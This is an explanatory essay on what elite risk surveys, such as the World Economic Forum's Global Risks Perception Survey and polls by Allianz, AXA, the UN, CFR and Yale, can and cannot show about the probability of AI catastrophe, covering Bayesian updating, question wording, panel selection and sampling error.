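# How much should surveys of elite risk perception inform estimates of AI catastrophe?

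## What do surveys of executives and policymakers say about AI?

Elite risk surveys are polls of executives, policymakers, risk professionals or invited experts about which risks they consider most serious. The best known is the Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS). The World Economic Forum, which hosts the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, gives it to its network of executives, officials, academics and civil society leaders and publishes the answers in an annual report. Insurers, consultancies, think tanks and the United Nations run similar polls.

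AI has risen quickly in the results. In January, the German insurer Allianz (2026) reported that AI was corporate risk managers' second-biggest worry, up from tenth a year before. In October 2026, AI came first, ahead of climate change, in the French insurer AXA's annual poll of risk experts. It had not done so in any of the twelve earlier editions, according to *AXA Future Risks Report 2026*, a summary by Ipsos, the polling company that works with AXA on the survey.

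Thousands of well-placed people put AI at or near the top of their lists of risks, but these rankings don't show how likely an AI catastrophe is. Respondents may put a risk first because they think it is likely, because they think it would do great harm, or because they have heard a lot about it lately. The list would look the same whether its top risk had a 50% chance of ending in disaster or a one in ten thousand chance. Whether such a ranking should change anyone's estimate, and by how much, depends on what the respondents had in mind and how good their judgment is.

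### Perceived risk and probability

An *AI catastrophe* is an event caused by AI that either kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes human control over the future. A cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals for a week would not qualify, and neither would a wave of deepfake fraud or the loss of millions of jobs.

*Perceived risk* is how serious a danger seems to the people asked about it. It can follow the real probability closely or loosely, and a survey alone cannot show which. One way to find out is to check people's *calibration*, the match between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives each of 200 events a 10% chance is well calibrated at that level if about 20 of them occur. But a respondent who ranks AI second among risks has not stated a probability, so nobody can check the answer's calibration.

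A *base rate* is how often a given kind of event happens. If burglars break into 2% of the houses in a town each year, the base rate is 2%, and a householder there can start from that figure, then adjust for locks and dogs. AI has never caused a catastrophe of the kind just defined, so anyone who wants a base rate has to take one from a wider class of events, and people disagree about which class to use. This is part of why expert opinion looks attractive as a substitute.

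### How evidence changes an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the standard method for working out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

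The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose someone in a windowless office thinks there is a 20% chance that it is raining, or odds of 1 to 4. A colleague walks in with an umbrella, which he brings on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4, so the odds become 4 to 4 and the probability of rain rises to 50%. Then a second colleague comes in with an umbrella, but she carries hers every day. Her likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 50%.

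How much a high ranking for AI should raise estimates of catastrophe depends on how much more likely executives would be to put AI at the top of a list if the world were heading for an AI catastrophe than if AI were going to bring nothing worse than lawsuits, fraud and lost jobs. If they would rank it about as high in both cases, a first place is no better evidence of catastrophe than a tenth. If they would rank it much higher in the first case, the ranking deserves attention even though it contains no probability.

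### The main surveys

The World Economic Forum collected answers for its latest Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS) between 12 August and 22 September 2025 and used 1,302 of the 1,564 responses it received, according to the method appendix of its *Global Risks Report 2026*. The survey listed 33 risks, including "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies". The Forum published the report on 14 January 2026, and it was still the latest edition in early December 2026, when the answers were more than a year old.

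AXA surveys a panel of risk experts and a sample of the public separately. In 2025, 3,595 experts and 23,000 citizens answered questions about 25 risks (Ipsos, *AXA Future Risks Report 2025*). The experts come from insurance and include AXA's own staff (AXA, 2025). The 2024 edition asked people to rank emerging risks by their potential impact on society over the next five to ten years (Claims Journal, 2024).

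The United Nations surveyed 1,300 "stakeholders" in 155 countries about 28 risks for its 2026 *UN Global Risk Report*. The previous edition, which used data from 2024, ranked risks by "importance", a score that combines how likely respondents think a risk is with how severe they think it would be.

Two of the surveys are about companies. For the Allianz Risk Barometer, 3,338 risk management experts in 97 countries and territories voted on the most important corporate concerns for the year ahead (Allianz, 2026). KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, polled 400 chief executives of large US companies and released the results in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported them for Fortune in *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*.

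The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts about AI alone. It collected 362 responses from its members and from partner institutes between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal describe the responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*.

| Survey | Panel | Date | Question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
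| GRPS (World Economic Forum) | 1,302 leaders and experts | Answers from Aug–Sept 2025 | Likeliest global crisis of 2026; severity over two and ten years | 8th; 30th and 5th, out of 33 |
| Risk Barometer (Allianz) | 3,338 risk management experts | Published Jan 2026 | Main company risks for the year ahead | 2nd (32%), up from 10th |
| AI and global order (Brandt and Segal) | 362 responses, mostly from North America | Answers from Apr–June 2026 | Spread of AI capability and state of AI governance by 2035 | 5% expect domestic institutions to keep pace |
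| Global Risk Report (United Nations) | 1,300 stakeholders | 2026 | Importance of 28 risks | Concern "rose sharply" |
| Future Risks Report (Ipsos) | Risk experts and the public | Published Oct 2026 | Top emerging risks | Experts: 1st, up from 4th. Public: 2nd, up from 7th |
| US CEO Outlook (Lichtenberg) | 400 chief executives | Published Oct 2026 | Risks to the company's prosperity over three years | Cybersecurity 1st (85%), with AI as a reason for cyber spending |

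### Near and distant danger

In the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS), the same panel ranked AI quite differently depending on the question and the time horizon. The Forum first asked each respondent to pick the single risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI came 8th with 4% of the votes, up from outside the top ten a year earlier. "Geoeconomic confrontation" (the use of sanctions, tariffs and investment controls as weapons) took 18%, and armed conflict between states took 14%. The Forum then asked respondents to rate the severity of every risk from 1 to 7. By average rating, AI ranked 30th out of 33 over two years and 5th over ten. The Forum counts AI among the risks whose scores rise most between the two horizons.

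AI ranks eighth in one list and thirtieth in the other partly because the first is about the likelihood of a crisis and the second is about severity. The rankings are also calculated differently. The first is a vote in which everyone picks one risk, so 4% of 1,302 people, or about fifty, were enough to put AI in the top ten. The severity ranking averages the ratings of everyone who scored AI, including the large majority who did not see it as the crisis of 2026. A small group with strong near-term fears can therefore place AI high in the vote even if the panel as a whole is relaxed about the next two years.

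The Forum suggests two explanations for AI's low two-year rank. Respondents may see AI's dangers as still some way off, or they may see them as part of other risks that are already here, such as armed conflict or misinformation. The ranks are consistent with both explanations. If the first is right, the panel expects AI itself to become much more harmful by 2036, which is at least a judgment about AI's future. If the second is right, respondents counted much of their concern about AI under other risks. Misinformation ranked 2nd over two years and cyber insecurity ranked 6th, so AI's rank of 30th would then understate how concerned they are about it.

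Another GRPS question is more relevant to catastrophe. The Forum asked respondents to rate the world's outlook on a five-step scale from "calm", defined as a negligible risk of global catastrophes, to "stormy", defined as global catastrophic risks looming. In this edition, it also asked them to rate each category of risk separately. Respondents were comparatively relaxed about technology. Over two years, 32% expected a calm or stable technological outlook, while close to two-thirds expected a turbulent or stormy geopolitical one. Over ten years, the calm-or-stable share for technology fell to 18%, still high compared with the other categories. Close to three-quarters chose one of the two worst options for the environment.

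AI's ten-year ranking is hard to read as a forecast of disaster, because the same panel was more worried about climate and war than about technology when the answer options explicitly mentioned global catastrophe. However, "technology" covers much besides AI. The most common answer for technology over two years was also the middle option, "unsettled", which stands for a "moderate" risk of global catastrophes, so the people who chose it still saw some risk.

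A long horizon does not explain every high ranking. Allianz published its results on the same day as the Forum, 14 January 2026, and its respondents put AI second for the *coming year*. Both surveys used large panels of professionals, but the Forum's panel put AI close to the bottom of its near-term list. The panels were considering different harms, because the Forum had asked about harm to populations, the economy and the environment on a global scale, and Allianz had asked about harm to companies.

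### What respondents have in mind

The Allianz category is "Artificial intelligence", with implementation challenges, liability exposures and misinformation as examples in brackets. Allianz (2026) sorts its respondents' worries into operational, legal and reputational ones, including errors that spread through automated workflows, breaches of new regulations, and brand damage from biased decisions or data leaks. The operational list includes "misaligned systems" beside business interruption. AI safety researchers use "misaligned" for systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, but a risk manager who worries about a misaligned system in this setting is probably thinking of a costly outage.

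Of the 1,084 Allianz respondents who answered a question about AI's impact on their industry, 44% saw more benefits than risks and 19% saw more risks than benefits. Someone who sees more benefits can still name AI as a top risk, because a technology that a company depends on can also hurt it. Many of the 32% who named AI may have had this kind of risk in mind, and if so, their answers provide almost no evidence about whether AI threatens humanity's survival.

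Cybersecurity was the top risk among the chief executives KPMG surveyed. Eighty-five per cent said cybercrime and cyber insecurity would affect their organisation's prosperity over the next three years, a larger share than for inflation, geopolitics or the pace of technological change. Lichtenberg reports that 78% cited targeted attacks and social engineering that use AI as a reason for spending more on cyber defence, 76% cited malware or phishing made with the help of AI, and 73% were worried about what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) might do to privacy and company data. This seems to fit the Forum's second explanation, since a ranking with separate entries for AI and cyber would have counted much of this concern under cyber.

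The wording of an option can also change which one tops the list. In KPMG's *CEO Outlook Pulse 2026*, a smaller poll from earlier in the year, the top factor for company prosperity was "the pace of AI innovation and risk management", which 60% of chief executives chose. An executive could pick that phrase as easily out of excitement as out of fear, so the result isn't good evidence that concern about AI led the list early in 2026 and then gave way to concern about hackers.

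AXA and the UN ask about risks to society as a whole, but both group AI with other concerns. AXA's category combines AI with big data. In its *2024 Future Risks Report*, people who chose that category said their main concern was threats to human rights and interests, which could include surveillance, discrimination and the misuse of personal data. The UN reports a sharp rise in concern about "AI and frontier technologies, including the risk of power concentration". Its previous edition listed negative outcomes of AI separately from technology-driven power concentration. Concentrating power in a few companies or states could do enormous damage, but some humans would still be in control, so it would not count as an AI catastrophe unless something worse followed.

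The surveys did not offer catastrophe as an option, so these results are not evidence that respondents think one unlikely. A risk manager who fears both a copyright suit and humans losing control of the future ticks the same box for AI as one who fears only the suit. This makes the likelihood ratio hard to estimate, because worries about copyright suits, phishing and leaked data would be enough to push AI up these lists whether or not a catastrophe was coming.

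### Doubts about governments

The surveys come closer to agreement on preparedness, with few respondents thinking that public institutions are ready for AI. Among the AXA experts who placed AI among their top risks, 54% called it rapidly emerging and 9% (3% in Europe) thought public authorities were well prepared for it. These percentages exclude experts who did not rank AI highly, who may well be less worried about the authorities' preparedness too.

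The CFR panel was about as pessimistic. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to be keeping pace with AI by 2035. More than 80% rated the likely coherence of international AI governance below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the median answer was 29. Although the panelists largely agreed that governments would fall behind, they were deeply divided over how widely the ability to build the most advanced systems would spread. 46% expected it to stay with a few actors, 54% expected it to spread to dozens, and only a tenth gave an answer near the middle.

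A panel like this may be most useful for its opinions about institutions. When CFR asked respondents to grade their own knowledge, 73% put themselves in the top two of five levels for international relations or global governance, and 39% did so for technical developments in AI. The respondents have reason to know how slowly treaties and agencies move. If the chance of a catastrophe depends partly on whether regulators would notice a dangerous system and stop it, their doubts about institutions are relevant. But weak institutions lead to a catastrophe only if someone builds a system dangerous enough to cause one, and the panel's answers don't directly help estimate how likely that is.

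The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey *AI and the Next Global Order* has no question about the probability of an AI catastrophe. In the closest item, respondents said how much a serious AI accident or security incident with international repercussions would shift their expectations if it happened within three years. More than 70% said it would push the world towards more coherent governance, and a binding treaty drew a similar response. CFR's summary for general readers, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, describes this as more than 70% saying that a serious accident is "the most likely trigger for change". A reader could easily conclude that seven in ten foreign policy experts expect a disaster, when the respondents had only said what effect they thought one would have.

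The panel did assess one severe danger, conflict between great powers, which could kill an enormous number of people. Respondents judged that the use of AI in military systems makes such conflict more likely, citing loss of control over autonomous systems, faster cyberattacks and rushed decisions among their reasons. However, the question only asked whether AI makes conflict more or less likely, so the answers don't show how large respondents thought the effect was.

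It is harder to say what policymakers think. Of the 232 CFR respondents who gave details about themselves, 12%, or roughly 28 people, worked in national government. The GRPS panel also includes officials, and the Forum reports some of their answers separately. For example, government respondents ranked the concentration of strategic resources and technologies 10th on their ten-year list, while the panel as a whole ranked it 11th. Officials are only some of the respondents in both surveys, so it would be unwise to treat either result as the view of a government or a parliament.

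### A sudden rise

AI's climb up the rankings was less steady than the headlines suggest. In the Allianz Risk Barometer, it ranked 11th, 12th, 14th, 12th and 10th from 2021 to 2025, then jumped to 2nd in 2026. The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 had little visible effect on that ranking. AXA's experts ranked AI 4th in both 2024 and 2025 and 1st in 2026, while the public ranked it 7th, 7th and 2nd. In the World Economic Forum's 2022 results, only two technological risks made the top ten: cyber insecurity, 7th over two years, and "adverse tech advances", 8th over ten. The Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) points out that in the latest results two made the two-year list and three the ten-year list, and that AI has its own entry.

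A jump like this has innocent explanations. AI systems became much more capable and many more companies began to use them, so people had more reason to worry. Ranks also exaggerate movement when several risks have similar scores, because a small change in opinion can move one of them past the others. In the AXA figures, experts and the public moved together. After a year in which neither ranking changed, AI rose three places among insurance professionals and five among ordinary citizens. If the experts had been drawing on special knowledge of the risk, one might have expected them to move first. The timing suggests that both groups were reacting to something everyone could see, either the technology itself or the coverage of it.

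Insurers can compare perceived risk with actual losses, at least for everyday harms. Allianz has compared its 2026 risk ranking with its claims. Its *AI Risk* reported that the number of clearly confirmed AI-related losses was still limited, and that AI would not rank among the most significant causes of loss on claims data alone. Michael Daum, who heads the AI claims centre at Allianz Commercial, warned against taking comfort from this, because AI probably plays a part in many cyberattacks and frauds where its role can't be proved, and losses tend to arrive some time after companies adopt a technology.

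Both points are reasonable, and a few more years of claims should show whether the risk managers were early or wrong about liability and fraud. Claims will be much less useful for judging the risk of catastrophe, because a long run of modest losses would be compatible with a small chance of an enormous one. Insurers could not detect that chance from their records until it was too late.

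## What do the survey questions measure?

Respondents to the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS) never state a probability. Other polls do mention human extinction, but their results depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### How the GRPS works

The World Economic Forum asks respondents to vote on which of the 33 risks is "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale" this year, and they can explain their choice in a text box. They then rate the "likely impact (severity)" of every risk from 1 to 7 over both time horizons, and the average of the ratings is the risk's *severity score*. The Forum rejects responses that took less than two minutes. This cutoff is lenient, since a full response includes 66 ratings and two minutes would allow less than two seconds for each. Of the 1,302 people who voted, 1,105 rated the severity of at least one risk.

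"Likely impact" could mean either the harm a risk would do if it happened or the harm to expect after allowing for the chance that it won't happen. The World Economic Forum's key findings suggest that many respondents took it the second way. They ranked biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or hazards 28th over two years, sixteen places below online harms, but few can have thought that online abuse would do more damage than a nuclear war. The severity score therefore seems to mix harm and likelihood, and nobody can separate the two afterwards because each respondent may have mixed them differently.

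The AI entry, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies", covers many harms besides catastrophe. The World Economic Forum defines a global risk as one that "would negatively impact a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources", and a deep recession would do that. When the Forum describes the new risks that technology brings, it mentions labour markets, the integrity of information and autonomous weapons. Its chapter on AI is about jobs, societies and global security. A respondent could therefore easily give AI a 6 or a 7 without having thought of a catastrophe.

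### When the Forum asked about likelihood

Early editions did include probabilities. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2009* (2009), the Forum's Global Risk Network placed each of 36 risks in one of five bands for its probability over ten years, from "below 1%" to "above 20%". The World Economic Forum (2010) still showed likelihood in per cent. AI was not on the 2009 list, whose three technological risks were a breakdown of critical information infrastructure, the emergence of nanotechnology risks, and data fraud or loss.

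Later editions still measured likelihood, but on scales without units. For the 2017 report, respondents rated likelihood from 1 to 7 and impact from 1 to 5, according to Zurich's *Global Risks Landscape 2017* (2017). By 2021, both scales ran from 1 to 5. Sustainability in the Digital Age's *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2021* (2021), which applied the Forum's method to a panel of scientists, labels the ends of the likelihood scale "very unlikely" and "very likely".

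The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022* (January 2022) dropped the likelihood rating. Respondents chose nine of 37 risks and ranked them by the damage they could do within ten years, with nine points for first place, eight for second, and so on. The Forum explains in the technical notes that ranking allows people to answer "with more confidence" than rating from 1 to 5. It gives no reason for no longer asking about likelihood. The survey did ask when each risk would become a critical threat to the world, but that question assumes that it will.

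| Edition | Likelihood | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Percentage bands, over ten years | Dollar losses and number of deaths |
| 2017 | Rating from 1 to 7 | Rating from 1 to 5 |
| 2021 | Rating from 1 to 5 | Rating from 1 to 5 |
| 2022 | No question | Nine risks in order of severity, over ten years |
| 2026 | One vote for the year's likeliest crisis | Rating from 1 to 7, over two and ten years |

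Bringing back the old rating scale would help only a little. Someone who gives a risk 4 out of 5 for likelihood might mean 30% or 80%. The percentage bands were much better because a reader could tell what the assessors believed and check it against what happened later.

### Eighth and thirtieth

AI owed its 8th place in the vote for 2026 to about 52 of the 1,302 respondents, or 4%. If the panel were a random sample of some larger group of leaders, the standard error of that share would be

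√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,302) ≈ 0.0054

or about half a percentage point. The usual 95% margin is roughly twice as large, so the share in the larger group could be anywhere from 3% to 5%. Economic downturn came 6th with 5% of the vote and inequality came 10th with 3%, so a different draw of respondents could easily have put AI in either place. The Forum doesn't draw its panel at random, and the formula ignores any error that comes from that.

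The 52 people whose votes put AI in eighth place had much less weight in the two-year severity ranking, where AI came 30th. If they had all given AI the maximum of 7, and the other 1,053 people who rated severity had given it 3 on average, its severity score would have been (52 × 7 + 1,053 × 3) ÷ 1,105, or about 3.2, compared with 3.0 without the 52.

Pollution shows the opposite pattern. It came 24th in the vote, with about 1%, and 9th for severity over two years. Hardly anyone thought pollution would be the crisis of 2026, but much of the panel must have considered it fairly harmful.

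Panels of AI specialists also rank risks differently when the question changes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey of experts over several rounds, with 272 experts and 24 AI risks. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 8th when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by severity. One explanation the study offers is salience, meaning how readily a risk comes to mind regardless of its probability. The experts had rated severity only for risks in their own field, but they chose their top concerns from the whole list, including risks they knew mainly by reputation.

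### Why a rank fits almost any probability

Two executives could cast the same vote in the GRPS even if one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036 at 0.1% and the other puts it at 20%. Both would vote for "geoeconomic confrontation" if they thought a trade war was the most likely crisis of 2026.

Their severity ratings may not differ either. The first executive expects AI to put millions of people out of work within ten years and gives it a 7. The second is thinking of human extinction and also gives it a 7, because the scale goes no higher. Even if the second executive's fears led to a higher rating, AI would move up the ranking only if its rating rose relative to those of other risks, and people who are gloomy about AI may be just as gloomy about the climate.

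A panel of people like the second executive would probably rank AI higher than a panel of people like the first, so a high rank may be some evidence that the panel believes the probability is high. But the Forum publishes nothing that would show which kind of panel it has, and either kind could rank AI 5th over a ten-year horizon.

On the 2009 chart, 0.1% would have been in the lowest band and 20% near the top, so readers could have seen the difference. But that chart also had a ceiling, because its highest category for deaths, "more than 1,000,000", would have included both a severe pandemic and human extinction.

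### "Could" destroy humanity

A poll of chief executives in June 2023 asked about the end of humanity. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, ran it at the online Yale CEO Summit, and 119 chief executives responded. Egan reported for CNN, in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, that 8% said AI could destroy humanity in five years and 34% said in ten. The other 58% said this could never happen and that they were "not worried".

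A chief executive who thinks the chance of extinction within ten years is one in ten thousand can truthfully say that it "could" happen, and so can one who thinks the chance is 50%. The 42% is the share of respondents who considered the outcome possible.

The answer options may also have pushed the result in the other direction. The three published shares add up to 100%, so someone who thought AI could destroy humanity in thirty years had to choose between a date that was too early and "never". Someone who thought the danger was real but tiny had a similar problem, because "never" was the only option that included not being worried.

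Other answers from the same summit make the 42% look less alarming. Egan reports that, on a separate question, 42% of the chief executives said the potential catastrophe was overstated and 58% said it was not. He also reports that 87% said the potential opportunity was not overstated.

These figures also suggest that respondents did not all understand "catastrophe" in the same way. If all 119 answered both questions, at least 16% of them (58% plus 58%, minus 100%) must have said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that talk of its potential catastrophe was not overstated. Those answers are consistent only if they took "catastrophe" to mean something less than extinction. The calculation is uncertain because Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* reverses the split, reporting that 42% said AI could have catastrophic implications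 and 58% said it could not. CNN's account is probably more accurate, because CNN had received the results from the organisers and kept the word "overstated".

The claim grew stronger as other outlets repeated it. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, stayed close to the original, writing that AI "has the potential" to do so. Chief Executive wrote that the 42% "expected it might". Gizmodo's headline, *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity*, presented the possibility as a prediction. A reader who saw only that headline would conclude that two in five CEOs expected AI to destroy humanity within a decade.

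### What AI researchers write when nobody prompts them

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a team at University College London avoided suggestive answer options by asking AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team collected researchers' names from 43,325 AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024 and invited 99,516 of these researchers at random. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team analysed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which included an answer to the open question.

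The researchers sorted these answers by hand. One of them read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories, which the team reduced to 51 before coding the rest. Each answer could go into up to three categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, or about 126 people.

The size of that last group depends on how the coders categorized answers. They counted "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as existential risk, but had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One disempowerment answer described humans eventually losing power as AI systems become more capable, which would be an AI catastrophe if it were permanent. All five categories add up to 12%. That overstates the share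 of people who worry most about catastrophe, because some answers fell into two categories and others were vague or about something milder. The real share is probably between 3% and 12%.

O'Donovan and colleagues see the result as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives, and as a sign that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology. The result shows that extinction was not the main worry of most respondents, but it doesn't show whether they thought it unlikely. A researcher who believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 100% chance of more misinformation might well write "misinformation", especially if it is already causing trouble. The answers also date from the summer of 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

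The UCL team did not intend the answers as forecasts. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the coding, explains that their value lay in showing how people close to the technology see its risks, "not in their predictive power". She adds that the 3% figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

### Open and closed questions

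The UCL survey also had a closed question, on which researchers most often ticked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime from a list of possible harms. On the open question, only 4.0% of answers were about privacy and 1.1% about training data. Many researchers evidently cared about the use of people's data once they saw it on a list, but few would have named it as their greatest worry. The difference is partly because ticking several boxes is easier than choosing one worry.

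The contrast is greater when the subject is catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts directly about this, and 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the UCL survey, 3.4% named existential risk. These results are compatible because a person can think a danger deserves concern and still worry more about something else.

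The argument for open questions is that they show what is already on people's minds. Respondents aren't given a list, so they aren't led to think it is normal for AI researchers to have a view on extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, raised this concern about a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability of human extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions, thought many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and declined to take part.

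AI Impacts, which ran that survey, has checked whether people who disliked the questions distorted the results by dropping out. Its *FAQ* reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last page, so dropouts can't have changed the typical answer by much. This is a good reply to one version of the objection, but it doesn't cover people like Dietterich, who never started, or the possibility that the questions influenced those who stayed.

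Another objection is that a closed question can produce an opinion where there was none. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most machine learning researchers don't have beliefs about AI catastrophe that a probability would represent well. They will give a number if asked, but according to the essay it means very little. If that is right, such a number would be more exact than a rank but not much more informative.

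The argument for closed questions is that open ones are bad at picking up unlikely events. If you ask homeowners what worries them most about their house, they will mention the damp, the boiler or the mortgage, but hardly any will mention fire. They may still think a fire is possible and want to keep their insurance. Asking them directly for the chance of a fire this year makes them think about it, and gives an answer that an insurer can compare with fire records.

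A closed question is better than an open one for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, provided that it asks for a number and specifies the event. The GRPS severity rating has a fixed list but doesn't ask for a probability, and its AI entry could refer to dozens of events. The Yale poll named a specific event but asked only whether it could happen. Open questions are more useful for finding out what a high rank for AI probably refers to. The UCL answers suggest that, even among specialists, this is usually something other than extinction.

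### "AI risk" as a market crash

Economists often use the phrase "AI risk" for risks other than catastrophe. The economics writer Duncan Weldon's *AI Risks* (Clark Center Forum, September 2026) begins with the public argument over whether AI might wipe out humanity, then turns to the risks that worry investors: overvalued shares, too much money in too few companies, and suppliers who lend to their own customers.

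The same centre's panel of finance experts answered in these terms when asked about AI and financial risk. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026), Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania agrees that there is a danger, citing the growing debts of the largest computing companies. John Cochrane of Stanford disagrees, comparing the boom to the bet on the internet in 1999.

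In a November 2026 Federal Reserve survey, 87% of respondents called AI a significant risk to US and global financial stability, up from 50% in the spring (International Business Times, *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy*, 2026). Macroeconomists polled in December by the Financial Times and Chicago Booth expected growth to continue for now, but named a collapse in AI spending as the likely cause of the next recession (Econbrowser, *FT-Booth Survey*, 2026).

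Someone who took the 87% as evidence of a higher risk of catastrophe could have even the direction wrong. Many investors fear that AI will earn less than its builders have promised, while people who fear a catastrophe usually worry that AI will become too powerful. A collapse in spending would leave AI companies with less money to train larger models and would probably delay any system capable of causing a catastrophe.

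## Who answers, and does the choice of panel decide the result?

The organisers of elite risk surveys start with people they can already reach instead of drawing random samples of executives, officials or experts. A survey's ranking of risks may therefore reflect the organisers' contacts as well as the risks themselves.

### How the panels are formed

The World Economic Forum recruits the panel for its Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS) from its own network. It reports receiving 1,564 responses in the latest round but not how many people it invited, so outsiders can't calculate a response rate. Of the 1,302 people whose responses it kept, 914 (about 70%) were still answering by the question on the outlook for technology.

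The World Economic Forum gives this profile of the 1,302:

| Characteristic | Make-up of the GRPS panel |
|---|---|
| Sector | Business 38%, academia 24%, civil society 13%, government 10%, international organisations 10%, other 5% |
| Region | Europe 37.3%, Northern America 19.1%, Latin America and the Caribbean 9.8%, Southern Asia 6.9%, South-eastern Asia 6.5%, Eastern Asia 6.1%, Sub-Saharan Africa 5.6%, Middle East and Northern Africa 4.9%, Oceania 4.5% |
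| Age | Under 30 11%, 30–39 12%, 40–49 25%, 50–59 30%, 60–69 16%, 70 and over 6% |
| Gender | Men 59.9%, women 40.1% |

More than half of the panel lives in Europe or Northern America. Just under a fifth lives in Southern, South-eastern or Eastern Asia, which together have more than half of the world's population.

The Forum also asks respondents for their area of expertise but leaves it out of the published profile, which counts professors as "academia" whatever they study. The number of respondents who understand how modern AI systems work could therefore be a few dozen or a few hundred.

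The United Nations recruits a different mix of people. For its first survey, which ran online from February to May 2024, it approached officials of member states, accredited civil society organisations, companies in its business network, risk experts and academics, and its own staff. It received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111. Most of those it rejected were less than 53% complete. The Forum might have kept many of these, because it requires only one answer beyond the personal details and at least two minutes spent on the survey. Risk experts made up 39% of the UN's final panel and civil society 35%, while business, the largest group in the GRPS, made up less than 10%. AXA's panel consists of insurance professionals.

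### Bias and sample size

*Coverage bias* arises when an organiser's list leaves out part of the group the survey is meant to represent. An AI engineer with no connection to the Forum cannot answer the GRPS, however much she knows. *Non-response bias* arises when people who ignore an invitation would have answered differently from those who accept it. *Self-selection* is a similar problem in surveys that people choose to join, such as a poll of the audience at a talk, because whatever drew them there may also shape their answers.

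A larger sample doesn't correct the bias that arises when some people are more likely to reply than others. Suppose an organiser invites 10,000 executives, of whom 20% fear an AI catastrophe. The fearful executives find the survey more interesting, so 20% of them reply, compared with 10% of the rest. The organiser receives 400 fearful responses and 800 others, and reports that a third of executives fear a catastrophe. Inviting 100,000 executives would produce 4,000 fearful responses and 8,000 others, which is still a third. The sampling margin of error would fall from about 2.7 percentage points to 0.8, but the estimate would still be 13 points too high.

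Nobody knows which way such biases push the GRPS. People who worry about the world may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about 33 global risks, which would raise the severity scores. That alone would barely change the ranking, because most risks' scores would rise together. It would distort AI's rank only if people's willingness to respond correlated with how much they worried about AI in particular.

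AI's position in the World Economic Forum's risk rankings has been steady since the Forum began using the current time horizons. The *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) ranked it 29th over two years and 6th over ten, and the 2026 report ranked it 30th and 5th. This steadiness suggests that random error is small, but it isn't evidence against bias, because an organiser that recruits from the same network every year will probably repeat the same bias.

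### Sectors, ages and countries

Every GRPS respondent has equal weight in the overall ranking, so business has almost four times as much influence on it as government. This matters less because the World Economic Forum reports "general alignment" among sectors, and among age groups, on the most severe risks. The differences it mentions are mostly near the bottom of the top ten. For the next ten years, academics and people in their sixties ranked armed conflict between states 10th, while people under 30 ranked biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and hazards 10th. For the next two years, younger respondents worried more about misinformation than about economic conflict between states.

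Earlier editions show differences of about the same size. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2025* (2025), business respondents ranked geoeconomic confrontation 6th among risks for the next two years, while officials ranked it 9th and academics 10th. That year, pollution was among the public sector's top ten risks for the next ten years but not the private sector's, according to Zurich North America's *Global Risk Report spells out top risks for 2025 and beyond* (2025).

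Many of these gaps are too small to mean anything. In the latest ten-year ranking, AI came 5th with a severity score of 5.28 and geoeconomic confrontation came 19th with 4.57. Fourteen places therefore separate risks whose scores differ by 0.71, or about 0.05 points per place. The government group has 124 members. If their ratings of a risk have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is plausible on a seven-point scale, the 95% margin on their average is

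1.96 × 1.5 ÷ √124 ≈ 0.26

or about five places in either direction. A risk that officials put 10th could easily have come 5th or 15th with a different set of officials.

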